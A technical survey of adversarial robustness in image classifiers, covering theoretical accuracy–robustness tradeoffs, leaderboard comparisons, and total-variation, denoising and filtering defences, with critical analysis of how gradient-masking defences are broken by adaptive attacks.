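A classifier can be robust if it rounds each input to +1 or −1 before adding them. Rounding undoes any change smaller than 1, so accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy. Linear classifiers cannot round their inputs, and Nakkiran proves that they all have substantial error under attack. He also proves that among linear classifiers that add up some of the inputs, high accuracy comes with low robustness. A classifier that uses one input has 51% accuracy with or without the attack. With three inputs, clean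 accuracy rises to 51.5%, but accuracy under attack drops to 13%, because the classifier is then right only when all three inputs indicate the correct class.

The rounding classifier also shows how a boundary penalty can favour the wrong classifier. Its boundary consists of many small faces, each perpendicular to one axis. Inside a cube centred on the origin, this boundary has more than 100 times the area of the linear classifier's flat boundary, so a penalty on Euclidean area strongly favours the vulnerable linear classifier. With the ℓ1 weighting that suits ℓ∞ attacks, the rounding classifier's boundary is instead about 40% smaller than the linear classifier's. The nonlocal penalty separates the two most clearly, since it counts nearly all inputs as exposed for the linear classifier and none for the rounding classifier.

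Rounding is simple, so Nakkiran gives a second example in which the robust classifier has to be exponentially more complex. The input is a string of bits and one extra number that faintly encodes the label. The label can also be computed from the bits, but this takes exponential time. An ordinary classifier reads the extra number and is always right. A small attack erases that number but leaves the bits readable, so a robust classifier exists, but it has to compute the hard function.

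These examples prove that the choice of classifier can cause a conflict between accuracy and robustness, but they do not show that it does so for images. The small networks of Mądry and colleagues, which learned nothing when trained against PGD, fit this explanation. However, the largest networks on the leaderboards also lose clean accuracy.

### Whether image classes are far enough apart

A robust and perfectly accurate classifier exists if inputs of different classes are always at least 2ε apart. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) proves this by constructing one. The classifier computes the distance from an input x to the nearest possible member of each class and outputs the class with the smallest distance. If x belongs to the class "cat", its distance is 0 to that class and at least 2ε to every other class. Moving x by ε changes each distance by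 at most ε, so no other class can come closer than "cat".

Yang and colleagues then measured the ℓ∞ distance between the closest training images with different labels. On CIFAR-10 it is 0.212, or 54 steps on the 0–255 scale. Attacks with a budget of 8 steps could make two images identical only if they were within 16 steps of each other. MNIST and a restricted version of ImageNet also have wide gaps, apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images in the ImageNet data. They conclude that current training methods, rather than the datasets themselves, cause the conflict between accuracy and robustness.

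This conclusion is stronger than the measurement supports, because a sample in many dimensions looks separated even if the underlying classes overlap. If 50,000 inputs were drawn from the problem of Tsipras and colleagues with 900 weak features, the closest two inputs of opposite classes would almost certainly differ by more than 2 in some feature. An attack with a budget of 0.2 can bring together only inputs within 0.4 of each other, so the data would pass the separation test, even though no classifier can be both 99% accurate and robust on new inputs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution.

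In their experiments, the most robust training methods were much more accurate on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, narrowed this gap for two of the methods and improved their clean and robust accuracy on test images. At least part of the usual drop in clean accuracy therefore comes from poor generalization, which better training can reduce.

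### The linear bound on training loss

The bound of Finlay and colleagues limits the cost of any penalty on the training set. Let L(f) be the training loss of a function f and R(f) its penalty. If f₀ minimises L alone and f_λ minimises L + λR, then

L(f_λ) ≤ L(f_λ) + λR(f_λ) ≤ L(f₀) + λR(f₀).

The first step holds because the penalty is never negative, and the second because f_λ has the lowest total. The training loss therefore rises by at most λ times the penalty of the unregularized function.

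This guarantee can be useful when λ is small. The undefended CIFAR-10 network of Finlay and colleagues had a mean loss gradient of 1.90 on test images. If the mean is the same on training images, a penalty weight of 0.01 can raise the training loss by at most 0.019. A misclassified image has a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.69, because its correct class has a probability of at most one half. So if the original training loss was close to zero, the penalty causes errors on at most 2.7% of the training images. With a weight of 0.1, the limit is 27%.

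The bound is uninformative when the unregularized network's penalty is very large. A function that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.30 and no penalty, so the regularized loss can never exceed 2.30. The largest loss gradient of the undefended network was 85, so for a Lipschitz penalty with weight 0.1 the bound allows a rise of 8.5. The bound is also uninformative for an ℓ1 penalty at the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. If the gradient's entries vary in size like normal random numbers, a mean ℓ2 norm of 1.90 corresponds to an ℓ1 norm of about 84, which multiplied by 8/255 gives an allowed rise of 2.6.

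The argument also works if any other function replaces f₀, so we can choose one that fits the data with a much smaller penalty. If the penalty uses gradients only at the training images, a flexible enough function can fit those images with almost no penalty. The bound then allows essentially no rise in training loss for any penalty weight, but that function may behave badly everywhere else.

The bound also doesn't distinguish useful penalties from useless ones. Finlay and colleagues give the example of a penalty that is 0 for constant functions and 1 for all others. It satisfies the same inequality, but it has no effect at small weights and, past some threshold, forces the solution to be constant.

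### How far the robust boundary moves

The previous section described which Bayes classifier adversarial training approaches as the attack budget ε vanishes. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounds how far the robust boundary can be from the Bayes boundary at a given ε, when any region is allowed as a classifier. The distance is at most of order √ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and at most of order ε if it is smooth.

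A one-dimensional example shows how the boundary shifts. Inputs lie between −1 and 1, class 0 has constant density 1/4, and class 1 has density (1 − x)/4. Class 1 is more likely to the left of 0, so the Bayes boundary is at 0. For a small budget ε, the boundary with the lowest adversarial risk is at ε. With ε = 0.1, moving the boundary from 0 to 0.1 raises the clean error from 37.5% to 37.625% and lowers the adversarial risk from 42.625% to 42.5%. The extra clean error is ε²/8, much smaller than the shift of ε, because the two classes are almost equally likely near the Bayes boundary.

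The idea of the proof is easiest to follow if both boundaries are smooth and the attack uses the ℓ2 norm:

1. Find the point of the robust class-1 region that is farthest outside the Bayes region for class 1. Call its distance from that region D.
2. Pushing the robust boundary outwards there exposes class-0 inputs at distance ε outside it and protects class-1 inputs at distance ε inside it. At the optimum, these two effects balance.
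3. At a farthest point, the boundary cannot bend inwards much more than the Bayes boundary does. The balance therefore forces the density of class 1 at that point to be at least 1 − Cε times the density of class 0.
4. Outside the Bayes region, class 0 is more likely, and the theorem assumes that its lead grows at least in proportion to distance. The density of class 1 is therefore at most 1 − cD times that of class 0.
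5. Both can be true only if D is at most (C/c)ε.

Nobody has proved that the robust boundary is always smooth enough for this argument. The full proof instead cuts a ball around the farthest point out of the robust region and checks whether the risk falls. Per unit of volume, the cut lowers the risk by an amount proportional to D and raises it by an amount proportional to ε divided by the ball's radius. If the Bayes boundary is smooth, the radius can stay fixed, so the cut would lower the risk overall if D were much larger than ε. If the Bayes boundary has corners, the ball may have to be as small as D/2. The increase is then proportional to ε/D, and it balances the decrease when D is about √ε.

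The theorem concerns the distance between boundaries, which does not translate directly into accuracy. It rules out stray islands far from the Bayes region, which an average error rate could hide. But how many additional errors occur depends on how many inputs lie between the boundaries and how strongly the data favour one class there. A small shift through a region with many inputs can cause many errors if the classes meet abruptly, although the theorem's assumptions exclude abrupt transitions.

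The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers. It is still compatible with Morris and colleagues' own theorem, which requires continuous densities and gives an informative bound only when ε is small enough for the constants not to matter. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, the strong feature takes only two values, so the data have no continuous density, and accuracy and robustness conflict at a fixed budget of at least 2η.

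Those constants are a problem for images. An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order ε^(1/(d+2)), which is 0.999 for a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) with ε = 8/255, so it allowed almost any boundary. The new exponents do not depend on d, and √ε is only 0.18, but in the smooth case the constant in front of ε grows in proportion to d. Here dε is about 96, and no two images are more than 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so this bound also allows any boundary unless the remaining constant is very small.

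The version of the theorem for finite datasets requires a number of examples that grows like ε^(−Cd), with C between 1.5 and 3. When C = 2, this is roughly enough to put a sample in every ball of radius ε². With ε = 8/255 and C = 1.5, two dimensions require about 32,000 examples, and 3,072 dimensions require more than 10^6,900 images. Photographs probably fill far fewer dimensions, but this doesn't reduce the number required because the theorem assumes data throughout the region.

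### Why a little smoothing can raise accuracy

Zhang and colleagues also allow any classifier, and they work out the best error rate that any learning method can guarantee for the hardest distribution of a given smoothness. If the distribution is equally smooth in all directions, the error under attack exceeds the lowest possible clean error by about

n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + ψ(ε),

apart from constants. Here n is the number of training examples, β measures how smoothly the true probability of class 1 varies, and α measures how rarely it is close to ½. The first part comes from having a finite sample. The second, ψ(ε), is the unavoidable added error from the attack, which remains even if the distribution is fully known. If smoothness varies with direction, the first part depends on an average over directions, but ψ(ε) depends only on the least smooth one.

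They also prove that no choice of classifier can avoid a conflict between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. In a one-dimensional case with β = 1, α = ½ and ε = 1/√n, the lowest clean error that a method can guarantee is of order n^(−1/2) above the minimum. A method that keeps to this rate has an excess error under attack of order n^(−1/3), while a method that may sacrifice clean accuracy can reach n^(−3/8). With a million examples and constants ignored, these two excess errors under attack are 0.010 and 0.0056. Both shrink as the sample grows, so the conflict is mild. The formula gives no useful number for images, since its first part alone is 0.993 with 50,000 images in 3,072 dimensions and α = β = 1.

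The same theory explains why smoothing can help or harm clean accuracy. The classifier of Zhang and colleagues divides the input space into windows of width h and fits a simple curve to the labels in each, so a wider window smooths more. In one dimension, their bound on the excess clean error is proportional to

h^(β(1+α)) + (nh)^(−(1+α)/2).

The first part is the detail that smoothing removes, and the second is the noise it fails to average out. The table gives the sum for β = 1 and α = ½, with all constants set to 1.

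| Window width | 1,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.179 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.032 |
| 0.5 | 0.363 | 0.354 |

With 1,000 examples, a width of 0.1 is much better than 0.01, because narrow windows fit the noise in the labels. A width of 0.5 is worse than either because it smooths away real differences between the classes. With a million examples, little noise is left to remove, and 0.01 is the best of the three. But the width that best protects against attacks stays at about √ε however much data there is, which is 0.1 for an attack budget of ε = 0.01. Using this width improves clean accuracy with 1,000 examples but increases the excess clean error sixteenfold with a million.

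Neural networks behave similarly. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy with few training images, especially on MNIST, but reduced it with many. Li and colleagues found that the total-variation penalty improved clean accuracy much more with 100 MNIST images than with 10,000. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, Finlay and colleagues found that a weak gradient penalty lowered clean error to 3.58%, while stronger penalties raised it above that of the undefended network. A weak penalty mainly removes bends in the decision boundary that fit chance patterns in the training sample, but a stronger one also removes bends the classifier needs to tell the classes apart.

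### What robust image classifiers lose

Bunzel compared each adversarially trained model on the RobustBench leaderboard with the best ordinary classifier and with an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture. The gaps in the table are losses in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Benchmark and budget | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model: mean (range) | Mean gap, same or similar architecture | Mean gap, exact architecture |
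|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.5% | 12.0 (4.3–54.8) | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.8% | 7.7 (3.8–11.5) | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.6% | 29.5 (10.9–42.3) | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.1% | 17.9 (9.5–38.1) | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary model exaggerates the loss of clean accuracy from robustness, because the ordinary model often has a better architecture or more training data. Matching architectures removes about a third to a half of the gap. The remaining gap is still large, especially on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and a tenth as many training images per class.

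The matching is imperfect. For 94 models, Bunzel had to use a related architecture, sometimes a smaller one that may be less accurate than the true counterpart. On CIFAR-100, only ten models have an exact match. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models also used extra training data, which probably makes the loss of clean accuracy look smaller than it is. On the other hand, researchers tuned these models for robust accuracy, and some could probably have kept more clean accuracy by giving up a little robustness.

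The most robust models do better than the average. The leading ImageNet model has 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the leading CIFAR-100 model has 75.1% and 44.8%. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 have an average clean accuracy of 62.6%, compared with 77.4% for those from 2024, the latest year on the leaderboard. The gap to the best ordinary model of the time shrank from 25.0 to 13.7 points over the same period.

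None of these figures isolates the effect of total-variation regularization, because all the models used adversarial training. The closest comparison is the ImageNet experiment by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, in which clean accuracy fell by 6.4 points with the gradient penalty and by 7.0 points with adversarial training.

The leaderboard also mixes many training recipes. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained the same ResNet-18 architecture several times and changed only the attack budget. They measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD.

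| Training budget | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD at 8/255 | CIFAR-100, clean | TinyImageNet, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 0.0% | 75.4% | 60.4% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 20.5% | 69.8% | 60.2% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 28.7% | 66.1% | 58.2% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 36.6% | 61.1% | 55.4% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 43.1% | 55.6% | 51.5% |

Clean accuracy falls at every step on all three datasets, and the first steps give the most robustness for the accuracy lost. On CIFAR-10, going from no attack to 1/255 loses 2.0 points of clean accuracy and gains 20.5 points under the strongest attack. Going from 4/255 to 8/255 loses 4.4 points and gains only 6.5.

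The same experiments suggest that lowering the budget is a better way to recover clean accuracy than lowering the penalty weight. TRADES with a low penalty weight reached 91.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 3.3% under PGD at 8/255. Adversarial training at 2/255 had nearly the same clean accuracy, 91.1%, and 28.7% accuracy under the same attack.

### Training methods that narrow the gap

Hou and Liu propose a single network that receives the expected attack budget as an extra input. An added module, which increases the parameter count by 4.6%, uses this budget to rescale the network's internal features. During training, the budget varies from batch to batch. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 93.9% clean accuracy when set for no attack and 45.2% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 when set for that attack.

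These two figures come from different settings, which give the classifier different decision boundaries, and a defender seldom knows in advance whether an image has been attacked. The method mainly avoids training a separate network for each perturbation budget, but it does not always match the accuracy of separate networks. On TinyImageNet with a larger architecture, its accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 21.8%, compared with 39.6% for a network trained only for that budget.

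In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) vary the strength of the training attack across images. They identify training images that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. On CIFAR-10, weakening the training attacks on these images hardly changed the network's robustness and, at a suitable strength, improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on the other images greatly reduced robustness.

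Wang and colleagues' full method combines weaker attacks on images near the decision boundary with a new penalty. To compute the penalty, they alter an image in two ways, such as shifting and mirroring it, and attack both versions. The penalty pushes the network's prediction for a blend of the attacked versions toward the same blend of its predictions for the unattacked ones. They report a better balance of clean and robust accuracy than 14 earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

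The nonlocal perimeter may explain why training with weaker attacks on these images loses so little robustness. As in the earlier example with overlapping classes, the adversarial risk counts an image that an attacker can flip the same as one the network already gets wrong, so adversarial training does not favor the more accurate of two boundaries with equal risk. A method that stops pushing the boundary away from images it cannot protect can recover some clean accuracy without giving up robustness.

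## Penalising variation between neighbouring pixels in images and feature maps

Some researchers defend against adversarial attacks by reducing an image's total variation, the summed change in brightness between neighbouring pixels, before the network classifies it. Others penalise total variation during training so that the network's first layer produces smooth feature maps. Both approaches depend on an assumption about what adversarial changes look like.

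### The total variation of a small grid

If x(i, j) is the brightness in row i and column j, the total variation of an image is

TV(x) = Σ |x(i+1, j) − x(i, j)| + |x(i, j+1) − x(i, j)|,

where the sum covers all pairs of adjacent pixels. For a colour image, one adds up the three channels.

Suppose a grid of three rows and three columns has 0.2 in the left column and 0.8 in the other two. Each row contains one jump of 0.6, so the total variation is 1.8. Raising the centre pixel to 0.9 moves it 0.1 further from all four neighbours, which increases the total variation to 2.2. Lowering it to 0.7 increases the total to 2.0, because the pixel moves away from three neighbours but closer to the one on its left. In a uniformly grey grid, changing the centre pixel by 0.1 in either direction would add 0.4.

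### Whether adversarial changes look like noise

These defences assume that adversarial changes are high-frequency noise, which rises and falls within a few pixels. Some are, but the definition of an attack budget doesn't require it. The table shows how much three changes add to the total variation of a plain grey image the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph. Each moves every colour value by exactly 8/255, so all three have the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms.

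| Change to the image | Added total variation |
|---|---|
| Checkerboard of brighter and darker pixels | 373 |
| Left half brighter, right half darker | 6 |
| Every pixel brighter | 0 |

The classifier determines which perturbation does the most harm. If the loss gradient keeps the same sign across large areas, the FGSM perturbation is smooth.

An image can also have high variation without having been attacked. One-pixel-wide vertical stripes that alternate between 0.4 and 0.6, like those in a woven fabric, give an image of this size a total variation of 595, which is more than the checkerboard attack adds.

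The 1992 denoising model can erase natural texture along with an attacker's fine ripple, and it leaves most of a wider ripple in place. If a row of pixels alternates above and below its mean, the model moves every pixel towards the mean by 2λ, or until the row is flat. Erasing a ripple of 8/255 therefore takes a λ of 4/255, which also erases any natural one-pixel texture of that height or less. But if the attacker arranges the ripple in bands eight pixels wide, the same λ moves each band by only 1/255, leaving seven eighths of its height. Flattening a wide band reduces variation no more than flattening a one-pixel band, but it changes eight times as many pixels.

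### BlurNet and stickers on stop signs

Sticker attacks fit the assumption better. The Robust Physical Perturbations attack uses black and white stickers to make a classifier mistake a stop sign for another sign. The attacker can alter only a masked area of the sign, but can alter it strongly, and must use printable colours. Raju and Lipasti (2019) built a defence against this attack in *BlurNet*. They used a network with three convolutional layers, the 18 most common classes of a US traffic-sign dataset, and 40 stop-sign images from the attack's designers.

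The stickers hardly changed the frequency spectrum of the photographs, but they caused sharp spikes in the first layer's feature maps. Raju and Lipasti therefore compared blurring the input with blurring these maps. Attack images made for the undefended network fooled it 90% of the time. A 5×5 blur of the input lowered this to 67.5%, and the same blur on the feature maps lowered it to 17.5%. Blurring the maps also reduced accuracy on the unmodified stop signs from 100% to 87.5%.

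To lose less accuracy, they replaced the fixed blur with a penalty that trains the first layer to produce smooth maps:

training loss + α × average total variation of the first-layer feature maps.

The architecture stays the same. The method leaves the higher layers alone because they carry useful high-frequency information, and filtering them made the network less accurate.

They then let the attacker see all the weights and try each of the 17 wrong signs as a target. In the table, the worst case is the target with the highest success rate. The adaptive attack on the filter uses only low-frequency stickers. The adaptive attack on a penalty adds the same penalty to the attack objective, to find stickers that leave the feature maps smooth. The last row shows adversarial training tested against the attack designed for the total-variation penalty.

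| Defence | Test accuracy | Mean success | Worst case | Worst case, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 49.2% | 90% | – |
| 5×5 filter on feature maps | 86.3% | 24.1% | 47.5% | 75% |
| Tikhonov penalty on feature maps | 84.5% | 5.4% | 10% | 47.5% |
| Total variation, α = 0.0001 | 85.6% | 7.9% | 17.5% | 20% |
| Total variation, α = 0.00001 | 82.3% | 8.5% | 30% | 25% |
| Adversarial training | 77.9% | 11.9% | 20% | 27.5% |

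Low-frequency stickers raised the worst case for the 5×5 filter from 47.5% to 75%, so smooth changes can get through a blur. The Tikhonov penalty, which had looked best at first, also lost most of its advantage. The stronger total-variation penalty was barely affected, and Raju and Lipasti call it truly robust.

The penalty's lead over adversarial training is small, since 17.5% of the 40 images is seven signs and 20% is eight. Under the adaptive attack, the worst cases are eight signs for the penalty and eleven for adversarial training, but adversarial training did better when averaged over all targets, with an attack success rate of 5.9% against 8.3%. The penalty has a clearer advantage in test accuracy, where it leads by nearly eight points. Adversarial training was also at a disadvantage because the network had trained against small changes to every pixel and not against stickers. If pixel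 values run from 0 to 1, the training attack was also crude, because it took steps three times as large as its budget of 8/255.

The 20% figure is also not a firm upper limit. With the weaker penalty, the adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, but an attacker who knows the defence can use whichever works better. The adaptive stickers also changed the images much less, by 4% of the image's ℓ2 norm compared with 22% for the standard stickers, so the extra term may have restrained the attacker. Raju and Lipasti report the low-frequency attack only for the filters, although large smooth stickers would be an obvious test of the penalty too.

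Ten steps of ordinary PGD with a budget of 8/255 fooled the undefended network and every smoothed variant 100% of the time. Raju and Lipasti conclude that no single defence works against all attacks and that designers should build defences against a restricted class of them.

There is also a more basic reason not to expect general robustness from this penalty: rescaling the weights can reduce it without changing the network's outputs. In a ReLU network, dividing the first layer's weights and biases by ten and multiplying the next layer's weights by ten cuts the total variation of the first layer's feature maps to a tenth, but every output and every adversarial example stays the same.

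### Removing variation from the input

In input denoising, the network stays as it is and the defender alters the image. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, argue that adversarial changes disappear in a simplified image because they "tend to be small and localized". Their method has three steps:

1. Keep each pixel with probability one half and discard the rest.
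2. Find the image z that minimises its distance from the input at the kept pixels plus 0.03 × TV(z).
3. Classify z.

Guo and colleagues' version of TV uses the Euclidean length of the difference between neighbouring rows and between neighbouring columns, instead of absolute differences between single pixels. The minimisation problem is convex, but the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that solving it for every image slows down classification. The minimisation also alters textured areas, though Guo and colleagues expected this to do little harm because the changes aren't designed to fool the network.

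They tested the method on ImageNet against an attacker who knew the network but not the defence. Without a defence, the four attacks nearly always succeeded. With variation minimisation, the network classified 30–40% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 76% of unmodified ones. Averaging its predictions over 30 random crops, which involves no smoothing, gave 40–60%. The attacks evidently depended on the exact position and scale of the perturbation, so variation minimisation may help partly by disturbing the image rather than by removing noise. When networks were trained on transformed images, the paper's best defence stopped 60% of attacks that used knowledge of the network but not the defence, and 90% of attacks made without access to the network.

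Guo and colleagues attributed the strength of their defences to non-differentiability and randomness. Athalye and colleagues found ways around both and reduced the defence's accuracy on ImageNet to 0%. Their attack had to make the network output a randomly chosen class, which is harder than causing any error. The root-mean-square change per pixel was 0.005, or about 1.3 steps on the 0–255 scale. The attacks in the original tests had changed pixel values by 8% on average.

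### How preprocessing can hide gradients

A preprocessing step g turns the classifier f(x) into f(g(x)). The attacker now needs an image x′ near x for which f misclassifies g(x′). Preprocessing does not change f, so f still misclassifies the same inputs. Because g must preserve what the image shows, g(x′) is usually close to x′. Most adversarial examples therefore remain in some form, even if the gradient no longer points to them.

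Suppose a classifier gives the right answer only when a pixel is below 0.52, and the pixel is at 0.50. The defender rounds the pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.05 before classification. Small changes to the pixel now have no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't tell which way to change it. But an attacker with a budget of 0.03 can raise the pixel to 0.53, which rounds to 0.55, and the classifier is wrong. Rounding has raised the change an attack needs from 0.02 to 0.025, but the attack now looks impossible to anyone who relies on the gradient.

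Athalye and colleagues get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation. The attacker runs the image through g as usual, but in the backward pass assumes that g returned its input unchanged. The attacker therefore computes the gradient of f at g(x) and uses it to alter x. This gradient is only approximate, but the errors largely average out over many steps. In the example, the attacker would use it to raise the pixel.

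If the defence discards a different random set of pixels each time, a gradient computed for one set may be useless for the next. Attackers can get around this with expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many random choices to find a change that works for most of them.

Preprocessing can give real robustness if it maps every perturbed version of an input within the attack budget to the same result. Rounding does this in Nakkiran's example, where unmodified inputs are always +1 or −1. It can't guarantee this for photographs, which contain every brightness level, so some pixels always lie close to a rounding threshold. Variation minimisation doesn't guarantee it either, because it leaves wide, smooth changes almost intact.

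### Denoising with a different output layer

*Adversarial Defense via Data Dependent Activation Function and Total Variation Minimization* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2018) combines the transformation of Guo and colleagues with a new output layer and training on both the original images and their variation-minimised versions. An ordinary network multiplies an image's features by learned weights to get class scores. The new layer instead compares the features with those of 500 labelled images and assigns labels that differ as little as possible between similar images. It does this by minimising a weighted sum of squared label differences, a graph version of Tikhonov regularization.

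Their results on CIFAR-10 show how much each part contributes. The table gives accuracy under three attacks at a strength of 0.02.

| Defence | FGSM | Repeated FGSM | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 20.6% | 4.7% |
| Variation minimisation only | 39.4% | 35.0% | 36.8% |
| Variation minimisation and augmented training | 66.6% | 61.5% | 62.2% |
| New output layer only | 71.1% | 43.7% | 11.9% |
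| All three | 71.8% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

On its own, variation minimisation lowered the network's accuracy under FGSM. Accuracy stayed at about 40% for most attack strengths up to 0.1, which suggests that most of the errors came from the loss of detail rather than the attack. Wang and colleagues note that people also find the smoothed images harder to recognise. Most of the benefit of smoothing appeared only after augmented training taught the network to cope with the missing detail.

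However, they computed every attack against the network without the smoothing step, then smoothed the attack images. These figures therefore measure protection only against an attacker who does not know about the smoothing. The defence of Guo and colleagues had passed the same weak test before its accuracy fell to 0%.

Another warning sign is that the network with the new output layer lost more accuracy on FGSM images made for an ordinary network (falling to 65.4%) than on those made for itself (71.1%). With repeated FGSM, the images made for the network itself did more damage, lowering accuracy to 43.7% compared with 51.9% for the others, so the new layer seems to mislead mainly one-step attacks.

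### Noise and edge-preserving filters in 2026

Newer work replaces variation minimisation with the bilateral filter, which has a similar aim and takes much less computation. The filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The weights shrink with distance and with difference in colour, so the filter blurs small ripples but keeps edges sharp. With a colour scale of 0.05, a neighbour that differs by 0.03 gets 84% of the full weight, while one that differs by 0.3 gets practically none.

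In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) add random noise to the image and then apply the filter 10 to 100 times. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.18, nearly six times the usual attack budget of 8/255. They combine this preprocessing with adversarial training of wide residual networks, a family of image classifiers. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack. The last column uses a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over several draws of the noise.

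| Network | No preprocessing | Noise and filter | Noise and filter, averaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | 58.3% | 67.2% | 62.4% |
| WRN-28-10, long training | 64.4% | 73.1% | 70.9% |
| WRN-82-12 | 71.4% | 74.3% | 73.0% |

For the smallest network, more than half of the apparent gain disappears when the attack accounts for the randomness. Stalder and colleagues report that their largest network beats the previous best result of 73.7% by 0.6 points under standard AutoAttack, but under the averaging version it is 0.7 points behind.

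Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, trained a WRN-28-4 with the same kind of preprocessing and attacked it with 20 noise draws per step. Its accuracy under this attack was 59.4%, about one point higher than Stalder and colleagues measured for this architecture without preprocessing. The training runs and test images differ slightly, so the remaining gain could be a little larger or smaller, but it is far smaller than the original nine points.

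For their own defence, they freeze the weights of a network already trained with TRADES and insert small adjustable functions before the activations. These functions add about 6% to the number of parameters, and they train only these, against attacks on noisy images. After training, they run the filter 50 times over each noisy input. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rises from 47.0% for the original network to 76.1%, with 82.3% clean accuracy.

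### How much of the gain comes from the filter

Stalder and colleagues never tested the filter without noise on adversarially trained networks, so their AutoAttack results do not separate the effect of the filter from that of the noise. For ordinarily trained networks on CIFAR-10, the filter alone barely helped, raising accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack from 0.2% to 1.0%. The next table shows how much the filter helps when noise is also used. For ImageNet10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they used an attack budget of 4/255.

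| Network | Attack | Noise only | Noise and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalder and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | PGD variant | 25.5% | 36.5% |
| Stalder and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Averaging over noise | 12.0% | 18.9% |
| Stalder and colleagues, ImageNet10 | Averaging over noise | 36.1% | 37.1% |
| Ye and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 70.0% | 76.1% |
| Ye and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack | 43.1% | 46.2% |

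The filter accounts for 6 of the 29 points that Ye and colleagues' defence gained on CIFAR-10 and 3 of the 23 it gained on CIFAR-100. The rest comes from the noise and the trained functions together. On ImageNet10, the filter alone raised accuracy under the averaging attack from 11.5% to 28.1%, but it added only one point when noise was already present.

Stalder and colleagues suspect that even this contribution may be partly gradient masking. Their preprocessing seemed to help most against large ℓ∞ changes and ℓ2 attacks, neither of which the networks had trained on. When they designed an attack that leaves out the noise and works on the filtered image, the extra advantage at large budgets disappeared, but an improvement remained at the standard budget.

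Ye and colleagues' results call for more caution. They computed the gradient at the same image for pairs of noise draws and found an average cosine of 0.001, so the gradients were almost unrelated. If the gradients have similar lengths, the part common to all draws carries about a thousandth of their squared length, and an attacker would have to average roughly 1,000 draws to make that part as large as the remaining noise. Their CIFAR-10 attacks averaged 20 draws per step, although successive steps also cancel some of the noise. Raising the number of draws from 5 to 30 lowered accuracy under PGD from 74.9% to 68.7% without the filter, and by less than one point with it.

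That stability could mean that the filter removes adversarial changes or that it makes the useful part of the gradient even harder to find. The gradient-free Square Attack lowered accuracy to 75.7%, compared with 79.6% for 20 steps of PGD and 78.3% for a 100-step attack with a different loss. Athalye and colleagues consider it a sign of gradient masking when a gradient-free attack does better than gradient-based ones.

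The defence depends on the noise. Without noise or filter, the adapted network kept 37.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost ten points less than the network it started from, so the training had made the classifier itself easier to attack. The complete system still kept 75.8% accuracy on images from an attack that ignored the noise, so the random draws do disrupt many attacks. An attack with hundreds of draws per step would show how much of the remaining accuracy reflects real robustness.

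### Smoothing feature maps during adversarial training

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, also smooth feature maps, but they combine this with adversarial training. After the first block of the network, they blur the feature maps with a Gaussian filter, mix the channels with learned weights, and add the result to the original maps. The table compares adversarial training with and without this step, using PGD.

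| Dataset | Clean accuracy, without and with smoothing | Accuracy under PGD, without and with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.9% / 80.3% | 67.7% / 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.5% / 80.8% | 54.3% / 53.9% |
| ImageNette | 70.8% / 66.6% | 12.2% / 13.5% |

Smoothing hardly changed robustness. On ImageNette, another ten-class subset of ImageNet, it raised accuracy under PGD by 1.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2. This is unsurprising, because the original feature maps bypass the filter and carry any adversarial variation past it. Bhusal and colleagues report no AutoAttack results, but a stronger attack is unlikely to show a clear benefit.

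The researchers wanted steadier saliency maps, and the smoothing did make the maps change less when they added noise to the image. In a study with 65 graduate students, 58% found the smoothed network's maps the easiest to understand, compared with 27% for those from adversarial training alone.
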